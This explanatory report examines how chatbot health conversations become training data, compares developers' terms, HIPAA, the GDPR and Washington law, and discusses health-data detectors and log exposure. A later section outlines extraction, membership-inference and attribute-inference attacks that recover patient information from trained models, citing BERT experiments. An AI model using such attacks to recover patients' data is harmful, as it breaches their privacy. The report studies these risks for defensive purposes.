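# Training AI on health conversations: privacy risks and the limits set by HIPAA and the GDPR

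## How health conversations become training data

People ask AI chatbots about symptoms, test results and medicines, and the companies behind the chatbots can use those conversations to train later versions of their models. The conversations are a form of interaction data, which is whatever users type, upload or rate while using an AI system, together with the system's replies. Most interaction data is unrelated to health. The health-related part consists largely of patient-adjacent conversations, which are about someone's health but take place outside formal care or at its edge, such as when a person asks a general chatbot about a rash. The two laws that matter most for training on these conversations are the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) in the United States and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in the European Union.

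In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, 34% said they use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). A quarter use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 18% to ask about things they are uncomfortable talking about. The health policy organisation KFF (2026) found nearly the same total, 32%, with a differently worded question about the past year. KFF also found that 41% of people who had used AI for health had given it personal medical information such as test results or doctor's notes, which is 13% of all adults. Of those who had uploaded such information, 65% were concerned about its privacy.

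OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, reports higher numbers. In *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), it cites its own survey, in which three in five US adults had used AI tools for health in the past three months. That is nearly double KFF's figure, though it covers a period only a quarter as long, and the Pew and KFF surveys are probably the safer guide. OpenAI's counts of its own traffic are harder to question because no one else can make them. In January 2026, it said healthcare made up more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages and over 40 million people asked about it every day. By July, it was reporting more than 300 million people a week, according to *OpenAI上线ChatGPT Health* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

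Someone might send an AI assistant this message: "My brother Daniel, 34, starts chemo at the hospital in Millbrook on 3 March. Can he keep taking his seizure medicine?" They could type it into a patient-portal assistant that an outside vendor runs for an Ohio hospital, into a general consumer chatbot in Ohio, or into that same chatbot in Germany. The default settings and the applicable law depend on which one they use. In all three cases, the person typing is the patient's sibling. Daniel may have no account with the chatbot, so any setting that controls training would be in his sibling's account.

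### From the chat window to a released model

When Daniel's sibling sends the message, it goes to the operator's servers, the model computes a reply, and the operator stores both in a log. The log entry normally also includes an account identifier, the time, and any files or ratings, which can make Daniel easier to identify than the message alone would. The message doesn't include his surname, but his sibling's account probably includes a surname, and Daniel may well share it.

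A developer first drops the conversations it has promised not to use, then tries to remove personal details from the rest. Developers describe this second step only loosely. In *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI commits to "take steps to reduce" the personal information in its training datasets. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, says it uses tools and automated processes to filter or obfuscate sensitive data. In an interview for Healthcare Brew's *How safe are chatbots for health data?*, Stanford privacy researcher Jennifer King explained that software can find phone numbers and Social Security numbers because they have a known structure, but a diagnosis that someone describes in their own words is much harder to catch. In the message about Daniel, a filter for names would probably remove "Daniel" but leave the details that he is 34, takes seizure medicine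 and starts chemotherapy in Millbrook on 3 March.

People read some of the chats too. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, found that Google and OpenAI both disclose human review of chats for training and warn users not to enter personal information they would not want others to see. They also cite reporters who interviewed contract workers reviewing chats for Meta. The workers said they routinely had access to identifying details, and the reporters identified at least one person from transcripts they had seen.

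King and colleagues found no detail in the developers' policies on how they process chats between the log and the training run, so what follows is the general method and not any one company's recipe. The most direct route is fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. A language model assigns a probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text before it. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce a loss:

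L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(token t | all tokens before t)

Here θ is the model's weights, and the sum runs over the tokens that the developer wants the model to predict. Each training step changes θ slightly to lower L. Developers commonly score only the chatbot's reply. Daniel's name is then a target only where the reply repeats it, although the question still influences the step because every probability is conditional on it. If the developer scores the whole conversation, the name, the town and the date are all targets.

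Reward training uses judgments in place of target text. Users or paid reviewers rate replies or choose between them, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. The reward model usually gives each reply a score r, and the predicted chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). The developer then adjusts the chat model so that its replies score higher. If Daniel's sibling gives a thumbs-down to an answer that ignored the seizure medicine, that click is one such judgment. It is useful only with the conversation it refers to, so the developer tends to collect the whole chat along with the rating.

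After testing, the developer releases the updated model, and everyone uses the same weights. Developers can repeat the cycle with new interaction data after each release, which is called continual learning. One chat among millions normally has a tiny effect on the model, but models sometimes retain specific training examples in a form that can be recovered (memorisation).

### Logs, memories and weights

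Suppose Daniel's sibling regrets the message the next day and deletes the chat. What that achieves depends on how far the information has travelled.

Deletion works fairly well if a conversation has only reached the log. The conversation disappears from the user's history, and Anthropic, for instance, promises not to train future models on a deleted chat.

The information may also have reached a memory feature, which keeps notes about one user and gives them to the model in that user's later chats. OpenAI describes adding relevant information from past conversations to new ones. With such a note saved, a chat about holiday plans in June could open with a question about Daniel's chemotherapy. The note does not change the model's weights and is not used in other users' chats, although the model would appear to have learned about Daniel. OpenAI warns that deleting the original conversation does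 not necessarily delete a memory made from it. The user has to delete both, and the company may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

People easily confuse ChatGPT's memory with training, partly because saved memories can become training data. OpenAI may train on them, as well as on chats, when the user has left the model-improvement setting on, according to its *Your Year with ChatGPT*. But memory and training have separate controls, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, so turning memory off does not stop OpenAI from training on a user's chats.

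Once the chat has been used in a training run, the model has no separate record of it to delete, because training on it changed a very large number of weights by minute amounts, on top of the changes from every other conversation in the run. Anthropic says that a deleted chat stays in training runs already in progress and in models it has already trained. For Daniel's sibling, the deadline for deletion is therefore the start of the next training run, and users generally have no way of knowing when that is.

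### What the developers' terms allow

Whether the message gets as far as training depends mostly on a default setting. King and colleagues compared the defaults at six US developers that, by some estimates, hold nearly 90% of the American chatbot market. They read 28 documents, made up of the main privacy policies as they stood in May 2025 plus the sub-policies and help pages that a user could reach from the policy or the chat window. They coded these by hand, using categories drawn mainly from California's consumer privacy law. Their main conclusion is that all six developers appear to train on users' chats by default. Their coding of the individual policies is a little less uniform:

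| Developer | Trains on chats by default | Clear way to opt out | Keeps chats indefinitely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | Not specified | Not specified | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Not specified | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Amazon's written policies do not mention AI training. King and colleagues counted Amazon with the rest because a notice in its Nova chatbot says that Amazon may retain users' interactions and use them to develop its services, including AI models. That seems a fair reading, but it means the finding for all six companies rests on an inference in Amazon's case. The evidence on Google's opt-out is mixed. King and colleagues coded Google as offering one, but in their discussion they grouped it with Meta as a company that offers no clear way to opt out.

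King and colleagues also write that all six developers seem to keep some chats indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks, so a "No" in the last column describes only the ordinary case. Google ordinarily kept chats for 18 months, or three years if human reviewers had seen them. Uploads matter because many people share test results, and Microsoft was the only developer to rule out training on the contents of files.

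The developers generally don't train on business customers' chats unless the customer opts in, and King and colleagues call this split between business and consumer terms a two-tiered system. The vendor behind the Ohio hospital's portal would normally have a business contract with the developer whose model it uses, so the message about Daniel would by default stay out of that developer's general training. That default does not determine what the vendor may do with the message.

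Anthropic was the exception among the six until the autumn of 2025, when it switched from an opt-in to an opt-out policy for training on users' chats. It now keeps chats for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days if not. OpenAI still trains on chats from personal accounts by default. Users can turn this off, which keeps new conversations out of training but does not delete old ones. OpenAI does not train on temporary chats, though it may keep them for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Both companies also promise not to train on conversations in their dedicated health products, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, but that promise does not cover health questions asked in an ordinary chat.

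OpenAI may also train on an entire ChatGPT conversation if a user who has opted out of training rates one of the replies. Anthropic similarly stores the whole conversation for up to five years when a user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and may train on it after detaching it from the user's account. Detaching the account doesn't change the text, so Daniel and Millbrook would still be in it. This gap in the opt-out is the one most likely to affect health conversations, because people who get an evasive answer to a worrying question have good reason to click thumbs-down.

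Other exceptions apply to fewer chats. OpenAI may train on sessions in its Trusted Access programmes, such as Daybreak, whatever the user's setting, to strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse. These sessions are unlikely to include health details. When Anthropic's safety classifiers flag a chat, the company keeps it for up to two years. It can also train on flagged chats even after a user opts out, according to *Anthropic Privacy Policy* (2026), a summary by the policy tracker ConductAtlas. A health chat that mentions overdose or self-harm could plausibly trigger such a flag.

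The information on Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft is older because it comes from their May 2025 policies. Several developers revised their terms during King and colleagues' study, so anyone planning around those four companies' policies should read the current versions first.

### The two laws in outline

HIPAA applies directly to covered entities, which are health plans, clearinghouses (firms that convert billing data between formats) and providers that bill electronically. It also covers business associates, the companies that handle protected health information (PHI) for a covered entity under a contract called a business associate agreement. PHI is identifiable information about health, care or payment that one of these organisations holds, so whether HIPAA protects a message depends first on who holds it. The Ohio hospital is a covered entity, its vendor is a business associate,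 and the question about Daniel is almost certainly PHI once it is in the portal's log. If his sibling types the same question into a consumer chatbot, HIPAA typically does not apply, as Epstein Becker Green point out, although federal consumer protection law and state privacy laws still may.

The GDPR covers almost anyone, in any industry, who handles information about an identifiable person and is established in the EU or offers services to people there. Its exemption for purely personal activity covers Daniel's sibling but not the chatbot company. The controller is the party that decides why and how to use the data, and a processor is a party that acts on the controller's instructions. A company that chooses to train its model on chats is the controller for that training and needs a lawful ground for it. If the chats contain health data, the company must also meet one of the exceptions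 in Article 9, which otherwise forbids processing special categories of data. These categories include data concerning health, meaning personal data that reveal something about a person's physical or mental health. The rules protect Daniel even though he never used the service. In Germany, the consumer chatbot company therefore has to satisfy Article 9 before it trains on his sibling's question, while HIPAA would usually place no such condition on the same company for the same question in Ohio.

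## Recognising health information in a chat log

A developer that wants to keep health conversations out of training, or handle them separately, first has to find them. What counts as health information depends on the law. HIPAA and the GDPR define it differently, and Washington State has a third definition, in a law aimed at companies that HIPAA does not cover.

### Three legal definitions

Under the HIPAA regulations as of July 2026 (eCFR, *§ 160.103 Definitions*), information can be PHI only if a health care provider, health plan, employer or clearinghouse created or received it. It does not have to include a name, as long as there is a reasonable basis to believe someone could use it to identify the person. The regulations exclude a few kinds of record, such as students' education records and information about people who died more than 50 years ago.

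The portal question about Daniel remains PHI even if the hospital's vendor passes it to another company that hosts the model, because the definition of a business associate includes subcontractors. A consumer chatbot company is not normally one of the four kinds of organisation.

Unlike HIPAA, the GDPR defines health data by whether they reveal something about a person's health, not by who holds them (Article 4(15)). Recital 35, part of the explanatory text at the front of the law, gives examples such as disease risk, medical history and treatment, and includes such data whatever their source. A chat log that reveals such information therefore counts as much as a hospital record. Both passages appear in *Case C-474/24* (2026), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose interpretation of the GDPR binds national courts.

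Washington's 2023 My Health My Data Act defines consumer health data as personal information that someone could reasonably link to a consumer and that identifies the consumer's past, present or future health status (Washington State Legislature, *RCW 19.373.010 Definitions*). The Act lists symptoms, vital signs, the use of prescribed medication and data showing that a person is seeking care. It also covers health information that a company derives from non-health information, including by machine learning.

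The Act defines a consumer as a Washington resident or anyone whose health data a company collects in Washington, and "collect" includes processing. An Ohio user could therefore be protected if the chatbot company does business in Washington and processes the chat there. Storing data in the state is not enough to bring a company under the main rules, according to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General's *Protecting Washingtonians' Personal Health Data and Privacy*.

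### Inferred health data in the EU

Many messages let a reader infer an illness they never mention. The CJEU considered this kind of inference in Case C-184/20, decided in August 2022. Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and a state commission published the declarations online. Some declarations would have named a spouse or partner, so a reader could deduce the person's sexual orientation.

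Article 9 of the GDPR forbids processing data "revealing" political opinions or ethnic origin, and data "concerning" health or sexual orientation. The CJEU rejected the argument that "concerning" requires a more direct link than "revealing". It pointed out that the GDPR's definition of data concerning health uses the word "reveal", and reasoned that a narrow reading would undermine the protection. The case was about sexual orientation, but this part of the reasoning applies to health as well.

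*Lindenapotheke* (CJEU, 2024) applied the same test to medicines. A German pharmacist sold pharmacy-only products on Amazon, and a competitor sued because customers had not explicitly consented to the use of their health data. The CJEU held that a customer's name, delivery address and order together were health data, because someone could use them to connect the person with the medicine and its uses. The products needed no prescription, so the buyer might not have been the patient, but the court found it sufficient that the buyer probably was.

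Under the ruling, the Article 9 prohibition also applies whether or not the inference is correct, and whether or not the company wants to make it. A chatbot company therefore can't avoid Article 9 by promising never to analyse its logs for health information. The pharmacy had to explain the processing clearly and ask for explicit consent, according to the CJEU's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-21/23* (2024).

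In July 2026, the CJEU held that the name of a prohibited substance in an athlete's body is generally not enough to reveal anything about the athlete's health. The case concerned four athletes who objected to Austrian anti-doping bodies publishing the names of athletes they have banned, sometimes with the substance involved. The substance's name can be enough in combination with other information, for example where the athlete takes it for a specific medical condition without having applied for permission. The CJEU left the Austrian court to decide on the facts.

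The two rulings are consistent if both depend on the likely reason for taking the drug. People usually buy medicine to treat something, while an athlete may take a banned substance simply to win. In a chat, the surrounding conversation usually shows the reason. The word "metformin" alone could come from a patient or a pharmacology student, but "my metformin makes me feel sick" almost certainly comes from a patient.

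The European Commission dropped a proposed change to the EU's treatment of sensitive data from its final Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*). EU member states agreed their own position in October 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026, *Digital rulebook*). They want to keep the existing definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*) and now have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

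The Commission's proposal would also make detection more important. The Council of European Dentists' *Digital Omnibus on GDPR* reproduces a draft exception to Article 9 for AI development. Developers using it would have to take measures to keep special category data out of their datasets and remove any they still identified. If removal took disproportionate effort, they would instead have to stop the data from reaching outputs or third parties. The exception could cover stray health chats in a general training set but not fine-tuning that needs health data. Developers would have to remove only the data they identified, so a poor detector would create less work than a good one. The main check on this is the duty to take measures beforehand.

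### Nine messages under the three definitions

The table applies the definitions to nine messages. It assumes that the user is logged in under their real name and, for the last column, that they live in Washington. The doubtful entries are interpretations that a regulator might dispute.

| Message | PHI in a hospital portal | Data concerning health (GDPR) | Consumer health data (Washington) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
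| "I was diagnosed with type 2 diabetes last week." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Metformin" | Probably | Unclear | Only if the company infers that the user takes it |
| "Which clinics near me offer IVF?" | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| "Give me a plan to run 10 km in under an hour." | Unclear | Probably not | No |
| "My resting heart rate is 48. Is that good for a runner?" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Put folic acid and antacids on my shopping list." | Probably | Probably | Only if the company infers a pregnancy or illness |
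| The question about Daniel | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Explain how insulin works for my biology homework." | Probably not | No | No |
| A pasted lab report with the name cropped out | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In a consumer chatbot, every entry in the PHI column would be "No", including the diagnosis and the lab report. In the portal, even the doubtful entries may be PHI, because having an account there suggests that someone is a patient, and information about the provision of care can itself be PHI. The vendor is therefore safer treating the whole log as PHI than trying to pick out the medical messages.

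The GDPR and Washington law differ most clearly on the shopping list. Folic acid is a common supplement in early pregnancy, and under *Lindenapotheke* the list is health data if someone could infer from it that the buyer is pregnant. The Washington State Office of the Attorney General takes the view that purchases of non-prescription medicine are health data only if the company itself draws an inference about the buyer's health. Its example is a retailer that gave shoppers a "pregnancy prediction score" based on their purchases.

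Washington has a more explicit rule on fertility than the GDPR. Its definition of reproductive health information includes efforts to research or obtain services, so it clearly covers the IVF question. Under the GDPR, the company would have to infer something about the person asking from the question, and that person might be enquiring for a friend. A probable inference was enough in *Lindenapotheke*, so the question probably counts as health data under the GDPR too.

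The GDPR is the most demanding of the three for a consumer chatbot, so a company that wants one detector for all its users should probably build it to the GDPR's definition. However, that detector will also exclude some American conversations that no health privacy law protects.

### How much health information people share

Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, measured how much health information appears in real ChatGPT conversations. They used full chat histories that paid participants in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria had exported from ChatGPT and donated in February 2026. After the researchers dropped users with ten or fewer messages, 179,057 conversations from 1,057 people remained.

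Software first replaced names, places and phone numbers with placeholders. Zaman and Hoque then gave the users' side of each conversation to Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta that they could run offline. They instructed it to assign each conversation to one of seven health categories and to score the privacy risk from 1 (no personal health data) to 5 (extreme).

The model found personal health data in 38,165 conversations (21.31%), though the paper's tables add up to slightly fewer, 37,828 (21.13%). The researchers rated 3.62% of all conversations as high or extreme risk. These typically named a hospital or doctor, contained a patient number, or disclosed a stigmatised condition such as addiction or HIV.

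About two-thirds of the health conversations in the 21% scored only 2, mostly because users gave their age, sex or job to explain a question, or described their diet and exercise. Those scoring 3 or more, where active symptoms start, made up about 7% of all conversations. The 21% is a reasonable starting point for a developer working to the GDPR's broad definition, though it probably includes some fitness chats that would not qualify. The 7% is closer to what most people would call a health conversation.

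That lower figure is also easier to reconcile with OpenAI's finding, based on far more traffic, that healthcare made up more than 5% of ChatGPT messages. The two are not directly comparable, because OpenAI counts messages while Zaman and Hoque count conversations, which contained about six user messages on average. A single health detail was enough to put a whole conversation in their health group.

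The sample does not represent the general population well. Two-thirds of participants were men, and 77% were under 35. Only nine people were 55 or older, so the age groups with the most chronic illness are almost missing. Health information appeared in 27% of women's conversations and 18% of men's, and in 33% of conversations from Brazil but under 20% from each of the other countries. A sample with more women or older people could easily give a higher overall rate. Participants also had to know how to export their data and be willing to share it, and people with the most sensitive histories may have declined.

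Zaman and Hoque also examined 7,051 saved ChatGPT memories from 766 users. They searched the user's message just before each memory for phrases such as "remember this" in several languages, allowing for spelling mistakes. They found such a request in only 4.64% of cases, so ChatGPT had saved the rest without one. OpenAI's help page told users they were in control of what ChatGPT remembers, but an earlier version also disclosed that ChatGPT might save details unprompted. The findings conflict more seriously with OpenAI's statement that it trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information proactively.

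The figures for health in those memories are less solid. The model put 41% of all the memories in a health category, yet gave only 18% a score above 1, where 1 means no personal health data. By its own scoring, more than half of the memories in a health category therefore contained no such data, and many were probably plain facts about age or occupation. Zaman and Hoque argue that memory turns passing symptoms into permanent traits, and their examples show this happening. But symptoms made up 4% of the health memories, compared with 16% of the health conversations, and the share at high or extreme risk was about the same in both, so this doesn't appear to be what usually happens.

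The study examined a version of memory that is no longer the default. By September 2026, OpenAI had moved users to a memory summary that doesn't list individual entries by default, and the data export no longer seems to contain them, so the study would now be difficult to repeat in the same way. Developers should still run their detectors on saved memories as well as chats, since memories can become training data. A note that "the user's brother Daniel is having chemotherapy" is shorter than the original question and states the diagnosis more plainly.

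### Building a detector

A detector for health content is a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into groups. The developer first turns the legal definition into written instructions, which people use to label a sample of conversations. The labels are useful only if they mostly agree with each other. In the ChatGPT audit, Zaman and Hoque each judged 200 of the model's decisions, and they agreed on 188 before discussing the rest.

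The simplest detectors look for drug names, diagnosis codes and units such as mmol/L. They are fast but miss anything that people describe in ordinary words. A trained classifier learns from labelled examples and estimates the probability that a conversation contains health information, and the developer chooses the threshold for flagging it. The third option, which Zaman and Hoque used, is to give a language model instructions and have it read the conversation. This is slower but handles context better. Sending logs to an outside company for screening discloses them, so Zaman and Hoque ran their model offline.

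Screening for health information should cover the whole conversation. A user might write "My brother has chemo on 3 March" and later ask "Can he keep taking his tablets?" A developer that screened messages one at a time would keep the second message because it looks harmless by itself.

A detector's recall is the share of health conversations that it finds, and its precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about someone's health. At the audit's rate, a million conversations include 213,100 with health data. A detector with 95% recall finds 202,445 of them and misses 10,655. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 786,900 conversations, or 39,345, its precision is 202,445 / (202,445 + 39,345), or about 84%.

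A lower threshold catches more health conversations but produces more false alarms. The second row shows what might happen if recall were 99% and the false alarm rate rose to 15%. Both pairs of rates are illustrative.

| Recall | False alarm rate | Health chats missed | False alarms | Precision | Health chats among those kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 5% | 10,655 | 39,345 | 84% | 1.4% |
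| 99% | 15% | 2,131 | 118,035 | 64% | 0.3% |

Precision also depends on how common health conversations are. If the true rate were 7% instead of 21%, the detector in the first row would find 66,500 health conversations and produce about 46,500 false alarms, so its precision would fall to 59%.

With each false alarm, a developer loses one usable conversation. Most of the lost chats would be homework, medical fiction and general questions about how drugs work, so the next model might get worse at explaining medicine to people who share nothing personal. If human reviewers check flagged chats, they will also read more people's conversations because of false alarms. Missing health information can have legal consequences, especially in the EU, where the CJEU has held that a mixed dataset collected as one block can fall under Article 9 if it contains a single sensitive item. For the German chatbot,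 a low threshold for flagging chats is usually better.

Misses are also harder to measure. In the audit's check, the model was right in 94% of 200 cases, but Zaman and Hoque drew those cases from across the health categories, so the result is evidence about the conversations the model flagged and says little about those it did not flag. They noticed that the model did not work on Nigerian languages such as Hausa, so it must have missed some health conversations.

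To estimate recall, a developer has to label a sample of the conversations that the detector did not flag. In the first row of the table, about 1.4% of these contain health data. A random sample of 200 would include about three of them on average, and has a 6% chance of including none (0.986 to the power of 200). A sample of 5,000 would include about 70, which is enough for a rough estimate of the miss rate. The developer should sample each language separately, because a detector can have good average recall and still barely work in one language.

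A detector can also create health information. If it labels an account "possibly pregnant" because of a shopping list, that label is consumer health data under Washington State law, even though the list alone may not be. In the EU, the label would be data concerning health even if it were wrong. It is safer to attach the label to the copy of the conversation under review, without the account identifier, and to delete it once the developer has decided what to do with the chat.

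### Messages about other people

The audit's instructions required the model to assume that any symptom, drug or test result belonged to the user unless the user explicitly stated otherwise. This works for most messages, but it can misclassify a student's question about a drug as a personal disclosure. The instructions also don't specify how to classify a question that is clearly about a relative, as when Daniel's sibling asks about a brother. A model could reasonably conclude that the user has disclosed nothing about their own health and score the message 1.

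The law protects the person the information is about. HIPAA defines the "individual" as the subject of the PHI, which in the portal is Daniel. In *Lindenapotheke*, the CJEU gave a nearly identical example, in which a customer refers to an identifiable family member in an order. Whether Daniel is identifiable in the chatbot's log depends on the details around his name. His age, the hospital, the date and his sibling's account together probably identify him. "Someone at work has lupus" probably would not identify anyone, unless the user had also named a small employer.

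The message may also count as information about the sibling. HIPAA treats a disease in a family member, including a first-degree relative such as a sibling, as part of a person's own genetic information. If Daniel has cancer, as the chemotherapy suggests, the portal log contains PHI about two people. The GDPR's reference to disease risk could lead to the same result in Germany, although Daniel's cancer is weak evidence of the sibling's risk unless the type runs in families.

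A developer training on chat logs needs to know whether a conversation contains health information and, if so, whether that information is about the user, another identifiable person, or nobody in particular. The user's training setting can at most reflect the user's own choice, so when a conversation contains health information about another identifiable person, the sensible default is to leave it out of training even if the user has opted in.

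## What stored logs and trained models can reveal

A health conversation can leak from the operator's logs or from a model the operator trained on it. Anyone who gets into the logs can read the full conversation. A model usually reveals only fragments, and someone has to find a prompt that produces them.

### Exposure of stored logs

The operator's own reviewers are the people most likely to read a stored chat. Using leaked documents, Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation, and rate the replies. The contractors do not see usernames, but OpenAI acknowledges that its filtering can miss sensitive details.

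*Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that reviewers can also see a summary of the user's saved memories above the prompt, which sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for before and where they may live. OpenAI warns on its page about Privacy Filter, the model that strips personal details, that the model can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has limited context. The question about Daniel would give it only two sentences of context. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about who reads their chats, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

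A breach exposes logs to people outside the company. In October 2026, the security news site Cybernews found that a storage bucket belonging to the AI platform 302.ai had exposed 17.6 million files. They included more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information (Tech Times UK, *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files*, 2026) and business documents (Abdullahi, *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files*, 2026). Cybernews did not confirm any malicious access, but that does not show that nobody copied the files.

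Health information can also enter an outside company's log without the patient typing anything. Johns Hopkins alerted 3,182 patients in October 2026 after a worker uploaded their data to an unapproved AI tool (Diaz, 2026, *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data*).

Users sometimes publish chats by accident. Many chatbots let users share a conversation through a link, which anyone who has it can open. In the summer of 2025, shared ChatGPT conversations appeared in Google's search results because users had selected an option that made them discoverable. OpenAI then removed the option.

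Courts can override a company's deletion schedule. In the copyright case that The New York Times and other news organisations brought against OpenAI, a magistrate judge ordered the company on 13 May 2025 to preserve output logs. The order covered temporary chats and outputs served to paying developers, which OpenAI had previously kept for only 30 days (Willison, *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, 2025). The judge wanted to find out whether the chats that users deleted contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of infringement, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025).

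The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). It also covered companies that built on OpenAI's models, unless they had a "zero data retention" agreement, under which OpenAI never stores the prompts or replies. OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. OpenAI still holds some data from April to September 2025, but not conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK.

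If Daniel's sibling had sent the question from Ohio in June 2025 and deleted it the next day, OpenAI would have had to keep it and might well still have it. If the sibling had sent it from Germany, OpenAI could have deleted it once the court's preservation order ended. If the question had gone through the hospital portal, the outcome would have depended on whether the vendor used OpenAI's models and had a zero data retention agreement. A court cannot order a company to preserve a log it never created, so not storing the chats is the most reliable protection here.

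In November 2025, the same judge ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million de-identified chats, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. OpenAI had proposed the 20 million sample when the publishers wanted 120 million, but later offered to search it and hand over only the chats that involved the publishers' work. The court required the full sample because unrelated chats could still be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). The court was satisfied that users' privacy was protected because the sample was reduced from tens of billions of logs, the chats were de-identified, and a protective order limited how the parties could use the data. OpenAI had not explained how users' privacy was at risk given the protective order, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT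 User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025).

OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025, but it allegedly contained so many redactions that the court called it unusable, according to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*. In July 2026, the publishers asked for sanctions and accused OpenAI of deleting ChatGPT logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. When an operator deletes or redacts logs to protect patients, the other side in a lawsuit may see this as destroying evidence.

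### What someone can learn from a trained model

Training lowers the loss on each piece of text that the developer scores. For most text, the model can do this by learning general patterns. Many sentences about chemotherapy mention a hospital, for example, so "hospital" becomes more likely in that context. No general pattern predicts "Millbrook" or "3 March", so the loss on those words can fall only if the weights retain something specific to this conversation, which is memorisation. Whether anyone can extract that information depends on what they already have.

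| Method | What the attacker starts with | What the attacker could learn about Daniel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extraction | Little or nothing, or the opening words of a text | The place and date of his chemotherapy |
| Membership inference | A copy of a text about him | Whether that text was in the training set |
| Attribute inference | Some facts about him, such as his age and hospital | Another fact, such as his seizure medicine |

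In extraction, an attacker prompts the model and collects its outputs. To find memorised text among them, the attacker can compare each output's probability under the target model with its probability under a model that was not trained on the same data. An output that is likely only under the target model is a good candidate.

In membership inference, the attacker usually calculates the model's loss on a text and checks whether it is lower than for similar texts that were not in the training set. For a general chatbot, a positive result shows little more than that the company trained on a message the attacker already had.

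Membership in the training set reveals much more when a developer tunes a model on the records of patients with a single condition. If a hospital trains only on the records of people with epilepsy, then everyone in the training set has epilepsy. An attacker with a document that never mentions the diagnosis, such as a discharge letter about a broken wrist, could learn the diagnosis by testing whether the document was in the training set.

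A test for whether someone's data was used in training can reveal a diagnosis without being very accurate. Suppose a hospital has 100,000 patients and trains a model on the 500 who have epilepsy. A test that flags half of the training patients and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 250 people with epilepsy and 995 without. A flagged patient then has a 20% chance of having epilepsy, up from 0.5%. If the test wrongly flags only 0.1%, the chance rises to about 72%. The false alarm rate matters more than the test's average accuracy. Even if the training set covers every condition, membership can reveal where someone received care.

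Attribute inference is the hardest of the three to interpret, because a good medical model should predict some facts about a patient from others. If a patient takes a drug that doctors prescribe mainly for epilepsy, a model can infer epilepsy without having seen the patient's record. The model has leaked training data only if it predicts better for people in the training set than it would have without their records.

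### Three experiments on patient records

*Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) tested whether someone with a patient's name could recover the patient's conditions from a model trained on clinical notes. The researchers used MIMIC-III, a public database of de-identified critical care records, and inserted random names where the real ones had been removed. They then trained BERT, a language model that fills gaps in text, on about 1.2 million notes covering 27,906 patients.

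Researchers gave a model trained on patient notes a sentence stating that a named patient had a condition, left the condition blank, and ranked the possible diagnoses by how well they fitted the blank. They scored the ranking by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true case ranks above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model scored 0.61. Ranking the conditions by how common they were in the records, without using the model, scored 0.93. Inserting the patient's name into every sentence of the training notes barely changed the model's score (0.62).

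The researchers also trained a classifier on the model's internal representation of each name and condition. It scored 0.917 with the patient's name and 0.932 without it, which suggests the classifier had learned which conditions are common but nothing useful about who had them.

A third test gave stronger evidence of leakage. Lehman and colleagues generated 500,000 text samples from each model. When a sentence from one model trained on the notes named a patient and a condition, the patient had the condition 23.5% of the time, against 12.2% for a standard BERT that had never seen the notes. However, the figure was only 4.2% for the model that had seen names in every sentence, which should have leaked the most if memorisation were the cause. The researchers suspected that its outputs contained many names but few conditions, and called the results inconclusive.

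This is reassuring about BERT but is weaker evidence about current chatbots. BERT is not designed to write text, and only 0.3% of sentences in the notes contained a patient's last name. Lehman and colleagues expected larger models and models that generate text to leak more, and advised researchers to release only models trained on fully de-identified data.

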